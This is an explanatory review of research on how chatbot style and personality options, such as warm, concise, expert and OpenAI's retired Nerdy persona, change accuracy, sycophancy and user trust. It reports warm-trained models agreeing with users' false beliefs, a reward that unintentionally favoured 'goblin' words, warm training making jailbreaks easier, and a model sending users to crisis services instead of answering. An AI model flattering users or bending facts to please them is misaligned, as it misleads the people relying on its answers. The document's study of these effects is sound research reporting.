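The gap between warm and original models depended on what else the user wrote:

- When the user expressed sadness, it grew to 11.9 points.
- When the user stated a false belief, such as thinking that London is the capital of France, it was 11 points.
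- When the user showed admiration or deference toward the model, it shrank to 5.2 points.

Sycophancy is researchers' term for the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes an example. When asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, the warm version of Mistral Small apologized for an earlier mix-up, told the user "You're absolutely right", and named John Swinney. The correct answer is Alex Salmond, whom Swinney succeeded.

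Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the gap. The warm models wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap from 7.4 points to 7.0. The training hadn't simply damaged the models either, since the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on general knowledge.

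As the most important check, the researchers trained models to be cold, using the same conversations but with the answers rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The 2025 version of the study did this with two models, and the published version added GPT-4o. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They made fewer mistakes than the warm models, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions tested. This suggests that the warmth caused the errors, although Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold answers may have differed in other ways.

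### Is warmth to blame?

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, October 2026) replied to the 2025 version. It argues that a mismatch between training and testing, rather than empathy, caused the declines. Casual conversations look very different from exam questions, so a model trained on them may get worse at exams whatever the tone. The earlier study didn't include the model needed to test this, which would be trained on the same conversations with their original answers.

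Shi and colleagues compared fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and prompting as ways of making a model warmer. They used 6,716 questions from 11 datasets, covering mathematics, logic, coding, facts, honesty, sycophancy, safety, medicine and empathy.

For fine-tuning, they expanded the earlier training data to 15,870 conversations and used three models with about 8 billion parameters each. They trained one version of each model on the original answers ("no tone") and another on warm rewrites. The table shows how many percentage points each version gained or lost on three tests that both studies used.

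| Model | Training answers | Trivia | Common misconceptions | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | No tone | −2 | −9 | −2 |
| Llama 3.1 | Warm | −6 | −9 | −3 |
| Qwen3 | No tone | −5 | −9 | −3 |
| Qwen3 | Warm | −9 | −6 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No tone | −14 | −3 | −10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Warm | −5 | −2 | −9 |

Every fine-tuned version got worse, including those trained without a change of tone. Training for warmth caused a larger decline than training without a tone change in four of the nine comparisons, a smaller one in four, and the same decline in one. In these models, at least, most of the decline came from the fine-tuning itself.

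This doesn't settle the matter, because the two studies trained and tested their models differently. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations and a higher learning rate, which makes each training step change the model more. This heavier training may have caused enough general damage to hide a smaller effect of warmth. Shi and colleagues also tested misconceptions and medical knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models usually did fine on multiple-choice tests and made their extra mistakes when answering freely, as a chatbot does. The mismatch explanation also doesn't easily account for the cold models, which learned from the same conversations as the warm ones and mostly did not get worse.

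Some of Shi and colleagues' own results suggest that training for warmth can do harm. They also trained the models on warm answers to another set of 4,803 examples, which resembled the test questions more closely. This caused little damage on most tests, which supports their argument. But scores fell by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen3 and 13 for DeepSeek on an honesty test, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true.

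When the answers instead used a tone suited to each subject, such as direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support, the honesty score fell by only 8 points for Llama and 6 for DeepSeek, and rose by 20 for Qwen3. The test has just 125 questions, so these figures are rough. According to the paper's abstract, warmth is not the root cause, but its discussion of the larger training set gives both the data and the choice of tone as causes. The results fit this second explanation better.

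The reinforcement learning experiment is preliminary because it covered only one model and one training run. Shi and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B mainly for empathy. Its empathy score on counseling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while its trivia score fell from 35% to 29%, its honesty score fell from 26% to 20%, and its mathematics score did not change. The reward included another model's rating of each answer's accuracy, but no check against a correct answer.

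Emotional messages can also affect models not trained to be warm. Shi and colleagues added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence to 1,664 questions. The unmodified Llama's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, and it sometimes directed people to crisis services instead of answering. However, most models became more honest.

Researchers also disagree about safety. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the original models. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that training models to be warm made them easier to trick into producing harmful text. To find out whether empathy or the training data was responsible, they created conversations in which disagreeable users get warm, calming replies. Like Shi and colleagues, they treat the effect of warmth as something better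 training data might change.

### Why a warm option is different from a warm model

Fine-tuning a model to be warm changes the parameters behind every later answer, and the training data can change other behavior along with warmth. If a Friendly setting only adds instructions to the prompt, it leaves the parameters unchanged, and the vendor can also include an instruction to put accuracy first. An increase in errors after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that selecting Friendly causes the same increase.

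It doesn't show that the setting is harmless either. If OpenAI also trains its models on its personalities, that training can spread a trait beyond the personality it was meant for, as happened with creature metaphors from ChatGPT's Nerdy personality.

The most relevant evidence comes from tests that used only a prompt. Ibrahim and colleagues gave three of their original models a system prompt that asked for warmth and closeness but told the model to transform "only your communication style". Accuracy still fell in some conditions, by up to 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B when users stated false beliefs. Overall, the effects were smaller than those of fine-tuning and less consistent across models and tests.

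Shi and colleagues tried the same warm prompt and seven alternatives on two other models. The table compares the warm prompt with a plain one that asked for accurate, concise answers without pleasantries.

| Test | GPT-4o mini, plain | GPT-4o mini, warm | Llama 3.1 8B, plain | Llama 3.1 8B, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 91.5% | 84.6% | 39.0% | 64.6% |
| Trivia | 73.2% | 62.0% | 66.4% | 69.2% |
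| Common misconceptions | 82.0% | 80.9% | 74.3% | 57.9% |
| Medical exam questions | 75.6% | 73.2% | 55.0% | 42.6% |
| Medical reasoning | 60.9% | 63.3% | 43.4% | 21.7% |

The same instruction had opposite effects on the two models' mathematics. Shi and colleagues think the long, detailed prompt helped Llama organize its work. The plain prompt's request for concise answers may also have discouraged Llama from working through the problems. GPT-4o mini's drop on trivia could be partly a scoring problem, because only exact matches counted as correct and a chatty answer may use different wording. Llama's medical results are more worrying because its accuracy on medical reasoning halved, while the only change a user would have seen was a kinder tone.

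More targeted instructions helped accuracy. When a prompt asked for warmth on emotional topics and directness on factual ones, GPT-4o mini scored 90.4% on mathematics and 74.6% on trivia, close to or above its results with the plain prompt. But its empathy score on counseling questions was 3.35 out of 5, compared with 3.67 with the plain prompt. The model seems to have applied the prompt's request to avoid unnecessary warmth even where warmth was needed.

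Conversely, asking for more accurate content can change the tone. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight widely used models in simulated conversations where a user repeatedly pushed for agreement. They scored sycophancy separately from whether the model acknowledged the user's feelings and respected their choices. The models tended to give in under pressure, but when instructed to put accuracy first, they overcorrected and became cold or dismissive.

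Pulipaka and colleagues chose difficult conversations. They built each scenario twice and, where possible, kept a version that another model had failed, so failure rates in their test are likely to be higher than in ordinary chats. A language model scored all the answers, and its ratings of coldness might differ from those of a person seeking support.

### Expert, formal and playful personas

Telling a model to act as an expert can make its answers less accurate. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports that accuracy on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge was 71.6% with no persona, 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one.

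In one example, Mistral-7B had to calculate the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36, because only a pair of ones gives less than 3. Acting as a mathematics expert, it counted nine outcomes below 3.

Expert personas did improve some open-ended answers. On a ten-point scale, scores rose by 0.65 for extracting information from a text and by 0.60 for science and engineering questions, but fell by 0.65 for coding. Hu and colleagues attribute the science gain to a more structured format that suited the language model doing the scoring, not to new knowledge. A user could also easily trust an answer more just because it looks professional.

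The effect also depended on the model. Models trained more heavily to follow system prompts lost more accuracy on the knowledge test. Almost any persona improved the reasoning, coding and science answers of two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's step-by-step reasoning, even when its expertise didn't match the question. The extra text in the prompt may have helped those models more than the role it described.

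An earlier paper, *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023), found less of an effect. Most personas made no statistically significant difference to the accuracy of six models on factual questions. Prompts that described the audience did slightly better than prompts that gave the model a role. The studies used different models and prompts, so they don't necessarily conflict, but neither supports the idea that an expert persona reliably makes a model more accurate.

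None of these studies measured accuracy when a model was told to sound formal or playful, so it is unclear whether Professional or Quirky leads to more factual mistakes than Default. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) found that the tone of a user's question can affect accuracy, but it did not vary the tone requested for the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst on neutrally worded questions, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did best on polite and other moderately worded ones. If a user writes more casually after switching to Quirky, the change in their wording could therefore affect accuracy even if the personality does not.

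Even when models restyle an existing text, they don't always preserve its content. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) had models rewrite people's chatbot messages in the voices of invented users and told them to keep the request the same. Nearly all the rewrites kept the core request, but only about three in four kept it exactly under a strict check. The others added or dropped something, or changed the scope.

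## Why do models change things the user did not select?

Four mechanisms could explain why an option changes more than its label names:

- The label leaves most of the answer open, and the model fills in the rest.
- Attributes that occur together in training text also tend to appear together in a model's answers.
- A model usually produces wording and content in one pass, so a different opening can lead to different facts and examples.
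- Training that rewards a style can also reward accidental features of it.

Several of these can affect the same answer, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### Labels leave most of the answer open

Like "simple", a label such as "professional" can mean several things, and the model has to choose among them. Even a longer description may leave some choices to the model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) includes part of the system prompt for ChatGPT's retired Nerdy personality. The prompt calls for "playful use of language" and says the world's "strangeness must be acknowledged, analyzed, and enjoyed". These instructions leave the model to choose how often to joke and about what.

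Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. They collected 60 requirements that a developer might have for explaining code, advising travelers or describing products, and wrote prompts that stated some and omitted others. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, but 22.9% for those that apply in particular situations, such as warning a traveler about the weather.

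Many caveats in a chatbot's answers also depend on the situation. A warning about a drug interaction matters only to someone who takes both drugs, and a label like Friendly doesn't specify whether to include it. Yang and colleagues also found that models' success in meeting unstated requirements varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as their success in meeting stated ones. Adding a style instruction changes the prompt, so it could change how the model handles requirements the prompt doesn't state.

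A style word can also have effects on a model's writing that people wouldn't expect. In *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) asked people which effects a style word should have, then searched two small models for effects that didn't match those answers. When told to write enthusiastically, Llama 3 8B produced text that was more dishonest than its ordinary version 97% of the time. When it edited text to be humorous, the result was more demeaning every time. These are the most striking failures from a deliberate search, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages don't indicate how often current chatbots do this.

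### Attributes that come as a package

Models learn from text in which some qualities usually appear together, such as formality and difficult words. This could explain why Chang and colleagues found that harder texts also came out more formal. It could also explain why concise replies seemed less expert in the study by Cho and colleagues, since expert writing is often detailed.

Cho and colleagues tried to fix the loss of expertise by asking Llama 3 8B for both qualities at once. The table shows how often the replies beat neutral ones on each quality, where 50% means no difference.

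| The prompt asked for | More concise than neutral | More expert than neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 81% | 28% |
| Expert | 48% | 71% |
| Concise and expert | 48% | 71% |

Asking for both expertise and conciseness gave the same result as asking for expertise alone, and changing the order of the two words didn't help. Other pairs were easier to combine. When Qwen3-8B's prompt asked only for politeness, its replies beat neutral ones on efficiency in 44% of comparisons. Adding a request for efficiency raised that to 64%, and the replies seemed even more polite.

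These results show that models link attributes, but not that training text is the reason. If the link arose only because two qualities occurred together in that text, it should run both ways. For example, if expert texts are more efficient than average, then efficient texts are more expert than average. But Cho and colleagues found that asking for expertise made replies seem more efficient, while asking for efficiency made them seem less expert. This is probably because models make replies more efficient by cutting the material that made them sound expert. Patterns in training text are therefore probably only part of the explanation.

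### An opening can change what follows

A model generates each word based on the words before it. If a Friendly answer about a sore knee opens with "That sounds painful", advice about rest and comfort may become more likely than a list of possible injuries, even though the opening contains no medical information.

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) tested how much a single token can change a model's answer. They took answers by GPT-3.5, swapped in other likely tokens at each point, and had the model complete each altered version 30 times. For one question, the model had to identify an actress. At first, the most likely answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. Once the model had written the name Mia Sara in its first step of reasoning, it almost always gave her as its final answer.

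The researchers found at least one sudden shift of this kind in 43% of answers to general knowledge questions, but in only 7% of stories. But the story test recorded only which of two given endings the model reached, so the characters and events along the way could have changed without affecting the result.

Most tokens seem to matter very little. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on two models with 8 billion parameters, using 200 completions at each point. With more completions, many apparent shifts turned out to be noise, but a few real turning points remained. The study used only multiple-choice questions, which may have fewer turning points than a request for advice.

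A model's first words can still affect what follows. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) reports that first words such as "First" and "Okay" influence how long a model reasons, although neither word specifies a length.

Models can settle parts of an answer before writing them. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) used a model's internal activity at the start of a story to predict which animal would appear later. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that models trained as assistants often settle on a topic before writing their first word. When given an opening about a different topic, the models became less certain about what to write next.

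A model processes the style instruction before it writes its first word, so the instruction could affect the plan for the content directly, as well as through the opening words. This mechanism is plausible for preset options but not yet demonstrated, because these experiments didn't vary a style setting.

### How Nerdy filled ChatGPT with goblins

A company that trains a model to follow a personality has to score how well each answer fits it. If the scoring also favors something that often accompanies the style but isn't part of it, the model will learn that too. This happened with OpenAI's Nerdy personality, and the company published a detailed account in April 2026.

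The first signs appeared in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its language for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI was not especially alarmed at the time.

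After GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase in mentions of "goblin", OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those mentions. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. The Nerdy prompt explained some of the playfulness, but the main cause was in training.

OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rates a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. To find the cause, OpenAI used its programming assistant, Codex, to compare answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The model could therefore raise its score by mentioning a goblin, which OpenAI did not intend to reward.

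OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit spread to responses without it. As creature words became more common in training samples with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it, though from a much lower starting point. People who had never selected Nerdy were affected too. A third of all "goblin" mentions came from responses under other settings, though some of those were presumably legitimate, such as answers about fantasy games.

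Reusing the model's own answers can make such a habit stronger:

1. The reward favors playful answers, some of which contain creature words.
2. The model uses creature words more often.
3. Developers include some of its answers in the examples for later fine-tuning.
4. The model learns the habit again from those examples, and uses the words even more.

OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" appeared suspiciously often, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

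OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favored creature words, and filtered those words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though users could never select Nerdy with that model. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex not to talk about these or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

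The goblin case is the best-documented example of an option affecting people who didn't choose it, because OpenAI could examine the reward, the training data and ChatGPT's answers. However, it is one company's account of its own product, and OpenAI did not report training a second model without the reward, which would have been the clearest test of the cause. Mentions of goblins were also unusually easy to find. If a reward for friendliness happened to favor answers with fewer warnings, there would be no single odd word to search for.

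### Can style be separated from content inside a model?

If a model represented style separately from content, developers might be able to change one without changing the other. Researchers test this with activation steering. As a model processes text, it computes numbers called activations. Researchers calculate the average difference between the activations for, say, formal and informal text. Adding that difference to the activations while the model writes should make its answer more formal. The technique requires access to the model's internals, so these studies use open models, mostly small ones.

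In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models toward about 50 behaviors, one at a time, and used another model to score the effect on 67 behaviors. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviors showed a significant side effect. The typical effect was small, at 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, but steering one behavior affected 22 to 33 others on average.

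About 64% of the variation in these side effects followed a single pattern, in which answers became either more elaborate or more terse. For example, steering a model toward deeper explanations also tended to make it take more initiative and be less concise. Answer length explained at most 19% of the side effects.

Some effects were also lopsided, as in the study by Cho and colleagues. Steering Gemma 3 4B toward thoroughness made it express uncertainty more, but steering it toward expressing uncertainty made it less thorough.

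Style can interfere with truthfulness too. In *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering*, Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025) made a Qwen model write like Shakespeare or like the classic Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. They found that some of the model's attention heads, the components that determine how earlier words influence later ones, were important for both style and truthfulness. In the Chinese test, the model gave truthful and informative answers to 32% of questions under a version of their method that didn't separate style from truthfulness, and 50% when the method did separate them. Few people ask a chatbot for styles like these, so the results may not apply to ordinary style options.

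How well researchers can isolate a style depends on the style, the task and the model:

- Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested 36 traits in two models. Formal and informal tone were among the easiest to produce, while rhyme was among the hardest. Many traits became weaker when the researchers moved from general questions to summaries and emails.
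- Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, had models answer the same prompt 30 times and looked for the main differences in their activations. In Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of these differences matched a style control that people had asked for. In DeepSeek-7B-Chat, only 35.3% did, because style was mixed up with the structure of the text.
- *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) describes an attempt to separate style from content in 20,000 news headlines. What the system learned as "style" was mostly grammatical structure.

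Steering isn't necessarily better than a written instruction, either. When Cho and colleagues steered Llama 3 toward expertise while prompting it to be concise, its replies were more concise than neutral ones in only 37% of comparisons, compared with 48% when they asked for both qualities in the prompt. Style and content are therefore partly separable in these models, but there is no sign yet of a control that changes only style for every request.

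### Why the same setting acts differently over time

A setting's effect can fade during a long chat. The style instruction stays the same length while the conversation grows, so it makes up a smaller share of the text the model works from. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found significant drift from the original instructions within eight rounds of conversation. The 2024 study suggests that this happens because the model gives the instructions less weight as other text accumulates.

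*Persistent Personas?* (2025) studied models told to play a character. As the conversation went on, their style, knowledge of the character and consistency all declined, and their personality traits moved closer to those of a model with no character. The decline was greater when the user was trying to get something done than when the conversation was about the character. If preset options behave the same way, a Friendly chatbot would gradually sound more like Default, especially during practical work.

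A model's persona also varies with the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured models' internal activity in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with no system prompt. The models stayed close to their usual assistant persona when discussing code or writing, but moved far from it when discussing emotional problems or AI self-awareness.

Much longer coding sessions can cause drift too. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models from 10 organizations and found substantial drift in some, mainly in tone and how they presented themselves. Some drifted almost immediately, others after dozens of steps, and one hardly at all. Condensing the earlier conversation, which programming assistants do to save space, did not reliably reverse the drift. Inserting a short exchange of about 78 tokens brought every model closer to its normal assistant tone.

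Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 to measure the effect of model updates. Most requirements were unaffected or improved, but 5.9% of those the prompt didn't state got worse by more than 20%, almost twice the rate for stated ones. For example, when the prompt didn't ask for text that was easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it than the May version. A one-word label states very little, so most of what a user likes about an option may be unstated.

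A habit can outlast the option that produced it. Mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell when OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, but they returned in GPT-5.5. Conversely, someone who pastes the old Nerdy prompt into their custom instructions may not get the old personality back, because newer models may no longer have the training that went with it.

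## How does the gap affect predictability and trust?

When an option changes more or less than its label suggests, users may find answers harder to predict, and they may trust them too much or too little. These are separate problems, and researchers use separate terms for them:

- Predictability is how well a user can foresee an answer's form and content.
- Trust is the user's willingness to rely on the answer.
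- Calibrated trust is trust that matches accuracy. A user with calibrated trust relies on a chatbot where it is usually right and checks it where it is often wrong.

A chatbot can be predictable without being trustworthy. If a concise setting always leaves out drug interactions, a user who knows this can look them up elsewhere. An option can also be only partly predictable. A user who picks Friendly can expect a warm tone but can't tell which facts the answer will contain.

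A user who has learned from experience how far to trust a chatbot can misjudge it after selecting a new option. Suppose the chatbot mentions important drug interactions in 90% of its answers under Default but only 75% under a shorter setting. If the user expects the shorter setting to change only the length, they will rely on its answers as much as they did under Default, which is too much.

### Two opposite mistakes

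Users who judge an option by its tone alone can trust the chatbot too little or too much. Suppose someone selects Friendly, asks about a sore knee and gets a stiff, clinical reply. The setting has failed, and the user may decide that the chatbot is unreliable and ignore correct medical advice. Another user gets a warm reply, concludes that the setting works, and doesn't notice that a warning about swelling is missing.

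A user who doubts correct advice can still check it, but one who never saw the warning has nothing to check and may become more confident in the setting with each pleasant answer.

Both mistakes are plausible because people generalize from the answers they have seen. Vafa and colleagues found that people were more likely to revise their expectations of a model after a wrong answer than after a right one. If people treat a failed tone setting like a wrong answer, they could come to doubt much else about the model. But the study was about correctness, and people may care less about a wrong tone than a wrong fact.

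### Eight sliders at once

Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, studied what people expect from a chatbot with an adjustable personality. Each of their 60 participants had three conversations with it, about deadline stress, a nightmare and leading a difficult team. Before each conversation, participants set eight sliders for qualities such as decency, vibrancy, neuroticism and subservience, each from 1 to 5. They could then change one slider after each exchange.

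Eight sliders with five positions each allow 390,625 combinations, and the system prompt defined each slider separately. One participant had trouble picturing how the chatbot would behave with all eight settings combined. Seven people asked for ready-made personalities as starting points. Participants also suggested a title or picture summing up the combined settings.

Small changes could be hard to notice too. One participant said that moving a slider "a notch or two" did not always make a noticeable difference, and 15 of the 60 said that adjusting the sliders had little impact. Others noticed clear shifts in tone. The system prompt instructed the model to make the differences "clear and unambiguous, not subtle", so users might miss even more of the changes in a product with milder instructions.

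The prompt also contained a hidden rule that participants couldn't adjust, which required the model to hold back its complete answer until the last of six exchanges. The top setting for serviceability, or helpfulness, called for solving problems "quickly and completely", so anyone who raised it to get a faster answer was working against the hidden rule. One participant found it "annoying how long it took to get the answer".

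On a five-point questionnaire, participants' average trust was 3.57 before the conversations and 3.85 afterward. This doesn't show that sliders raise trust, because no group used the same chatbot with a fixed personality. Participants also rated their trust in AI systems in general the first time, but in the chatbot they had just used the second time. People can have doubts about AI in general and still trust a particular chatbot that has been pleasant and helpful.

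The questionnaire also combines trust with predictability. It asks whether a system reacts unpredictably and whether it is hard to know what it will do next, but Jayasiriwardene and colleagues report only the combined score. They don't report whether the 15 people who saw little effect from the sliders trusted the chatbot less than the other 45 did, which would have been a rough test of whether a failed setting lowers trust. The conversations had no right answers, so they can't be used to judge whether people trusted the chatbot too much or too little.

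### Can people predict a chatbot from its instructions?

ChatGPT users see a personality's name and a short description, but not the prompt behind it. Publishing the prompt might not help them much. Karny and colleagues found that people misjudged most of the traits of chatbots they had designed themselves. A larger follow-up, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), tested whether people could predict a chatbot's behavior after reading its full system prompt.

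The 246 participants rated how strongly the chatbot would show six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, on a scale from −10 to +10. They then chatted with it for 10 minutes and rated it again. One prompt described a helpful assistant, and the other described a bold, opinionated AI that would play any character.

The researchers compared these ratings with scores calculated from the model's internal activations. By this measure, talking to the chatbot did not make people's ratings more accurate. The typical error rose slightly after the chat, from 5.7 to 6.4 points for the assistant and from 6.3 to 6.9 points for the role-playing AI.

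In a second session, some participants saw a chart of scores the researchers had calculated from the system prompt. Others saw a chart that updated after every message and highlighted the biggest change. The rest saw no chart. People with either chart made errors about a third of a standard deviation smaller than those without one, and the updating chart helped more than the fixed one.

People who never saw a chart became 0.41 points more confident, on a seven-point scale, that they could predict the model, although their predictions did not improve. That increase was barely statistically significant. Their trust also rose, by 0.27 points. They had used ordinary chatbots without sliders, which is another reason not to credit the sliders for the increase in Jayasiriwardene and colleagues' study.

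It is less clear that participants were wrong about the chatbot's behavior, because the scores measure the model's internal activations, not its text. The researchers had checked the scores against the trait levels requested in test prompts, not against people's ratings of the replies. One participant who asked for advice on making friends gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy. This counted as a very large error because the internal empathy score was negative throughout, but the researchers acknowledge that the replies read as supportive. Someone who chooses a Friendly setting presumably cares more about the replies than the activations.

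The charts also displayed the same kind of score that participants had to estimate, so their help is unsurprising. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, is small and old, so the study is better evidence that people can grow more confident without becoming more accurate than of how badly they predict the text of current chatbots.

### Longer explanations are more convincing

An option that changes an answer's length can change how much people believe it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this with exam-style multiple-choice questions and trivia. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) first chose an answer and then explained it, so the explanation's length could not affect whether the answer was right. In the main test of length, 179 people read explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

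GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in those with no explanation.

The researchers also measured whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who was guessing would rate a right answer above a wrong one about half the time. People did so 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, which is not a reliable difference. The long explanations therefore made people more confident without helping them spot mistakes.

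The models had useful information that their explanations did not convey. In a separate experiment with ordinary explanations, people told right answers from wrong ones about 59 to 60% of the time. The probabilities the models assigned to their own answers separated right from wrong 75 to 78% of the time.

The models wrote the short explanations when told to use as few words as possible, which is much like a concise setting. A concise setting could therefore lower people's trust in an answer, and a longer one could raise it. Less trust might sometimes be appropriate, since people overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions and concise settings can make some answers less accurate. But changing the length did not make people doubt wrong answers more than right ones, which calibrated trust requires.

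Stated confidence also strongly affected how much people trusted answers. They trusted answers that began with "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. When the researchers analyzed only the ratings where this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to the truth. If a Professional or Efficient setting removed an accurate "I am not sure" to make an answer crisper, users would lose a cue that helps them decide how much to trust it.

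These models are old, and most participants knew little about the subjects. In the multiple-choice experiments, people gave the model's answer as their own 82% of the time. An expert reading about their own field would probably be less impressed by length.

### Controls that do nothing

People can also be satisfied with a control that doesn't work. *The Illusion of Control* (2018) tested this with social media feeds, where users can't easily tell whether a setting has had any effect. People were more satisfied with their feed when it came with controls, even if the controls worked at random. When the feed didn't match their expectations, they often held themselves responsible. A chatbot user who gets a poor answer with the Professional setting might blame the wording of their question.

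A later study by a team that included Kristen Vaccaro, who worked on the original, found a much smaller effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) had 762 people browse a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that supposedly filtered posts by popularity but actually showed a random selection. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was equivalent to about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the increase of about 1 point from a fake slider in the original study.

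Satisfaction rose slightly among people who used a slider, real or fake, but not among those who left it alone. Only 28% of the people with the fake slider used it. The effect may have been larger in the original study because its feed showed only 10 posts at a time, so moving even a fake slider gave people something new to read, whereas people in the later study could keep scrolling.

Users can check a chatbot's tone more easily than a feed's popularity filter, so a tone option that did nothing would probably disappoint them. A placebo effect is more likely when users can't check the promised change. For example, someone who picks an expert setting may believe the answers are more accurate just because of the label.

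Users can also feel in control without knowing what a control has changed. Zhang and colleagues found that their interface of sliders and menus gave people a stronger sense of control. Results for Mallavarapu and Gu's writing tool were more mixed. Of 16 participants, 14 said its sliders took less effort than writing prompts, but only 9 felt they gave them more control. Participants were evenly split on which they would use for their own writing. These ratings don't measure whether people would have noticed a missing fact.

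### A friendly guide and a direct one

In *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026), 312 people tried to find an embassy on a city map with the help of a chatbot called NAVI. About half used a friendly version and the rest used a direct one. The friendly version's users were about 6% more satisfied with the conversation, and 76% of them found the embassy, compared with 62% of the direct version's users.

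The two versions differed in content as well as communication style, although the paper describes them as differing only in style. Both gave the same route, but the friendly version repeated instructions when people seemed confused and sometimes added tips about landmarks. The direct version gave no tips and clarified only when asked. The extra help may have mattered more than the warmth. If so, users benefited from a side effect of the friendly style, and someone who chose the direct version for its brevity would have lost that help.

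Satisfaction was a poor guide to success. Once the researchers accounted for style and other factors, people who had found the embassy were not significantly more satisfied than those who had not. Frequent chatbot users were more satisfied than others but less likely to succeed. Participants never learned whether they had picked the right building, so their ratings could not reflect the result. Someone who asks a chatbot for health advice may also never learn whether a better answer would have helped more.

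Another 158 people, who followed written directions without a chatbot, did better than either group. According to the paper's abstract, friendliness improved success only among women, but the difference in its effect between women and men was not statistically significant.

### What happens when users discover a side effect?

None of these experiments shows what happens to trust when a user discovers a side effect. Suppose someone has used a concise setting for months and then learns that it has been leaving out warnings. They might stop trusting that setting, or the chatbot altogether. They might also blame themselves for not asking about the risks, as people did with the social media controls.

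Hsu and colleagues warn that people who distrust settings may benefit less even from those that work. They call this a nocebo effect, the opposite of a placebo effect, and leave it to future research. The same could happen with chatbot options, but a user has to notice a problem before it can lower their trust. Users who see only one version of an answer can't detect many side effects, so their continued trust is not good evidence that an option is harmless.

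There is also no direct test, with preset options, of the two mistakes of doubting correct content because the tone is wrong and overlooking missing content because the tone is right. Such a test would have to vary tone and content separately, which these studies did not do. The studies were also short. People browsed the feed for one minute, had at most eight minutes to find the embassy, and chatted for 20 minutes in total in the study of system prompts. Trust in an option that someone uses every day could develop quite differently.

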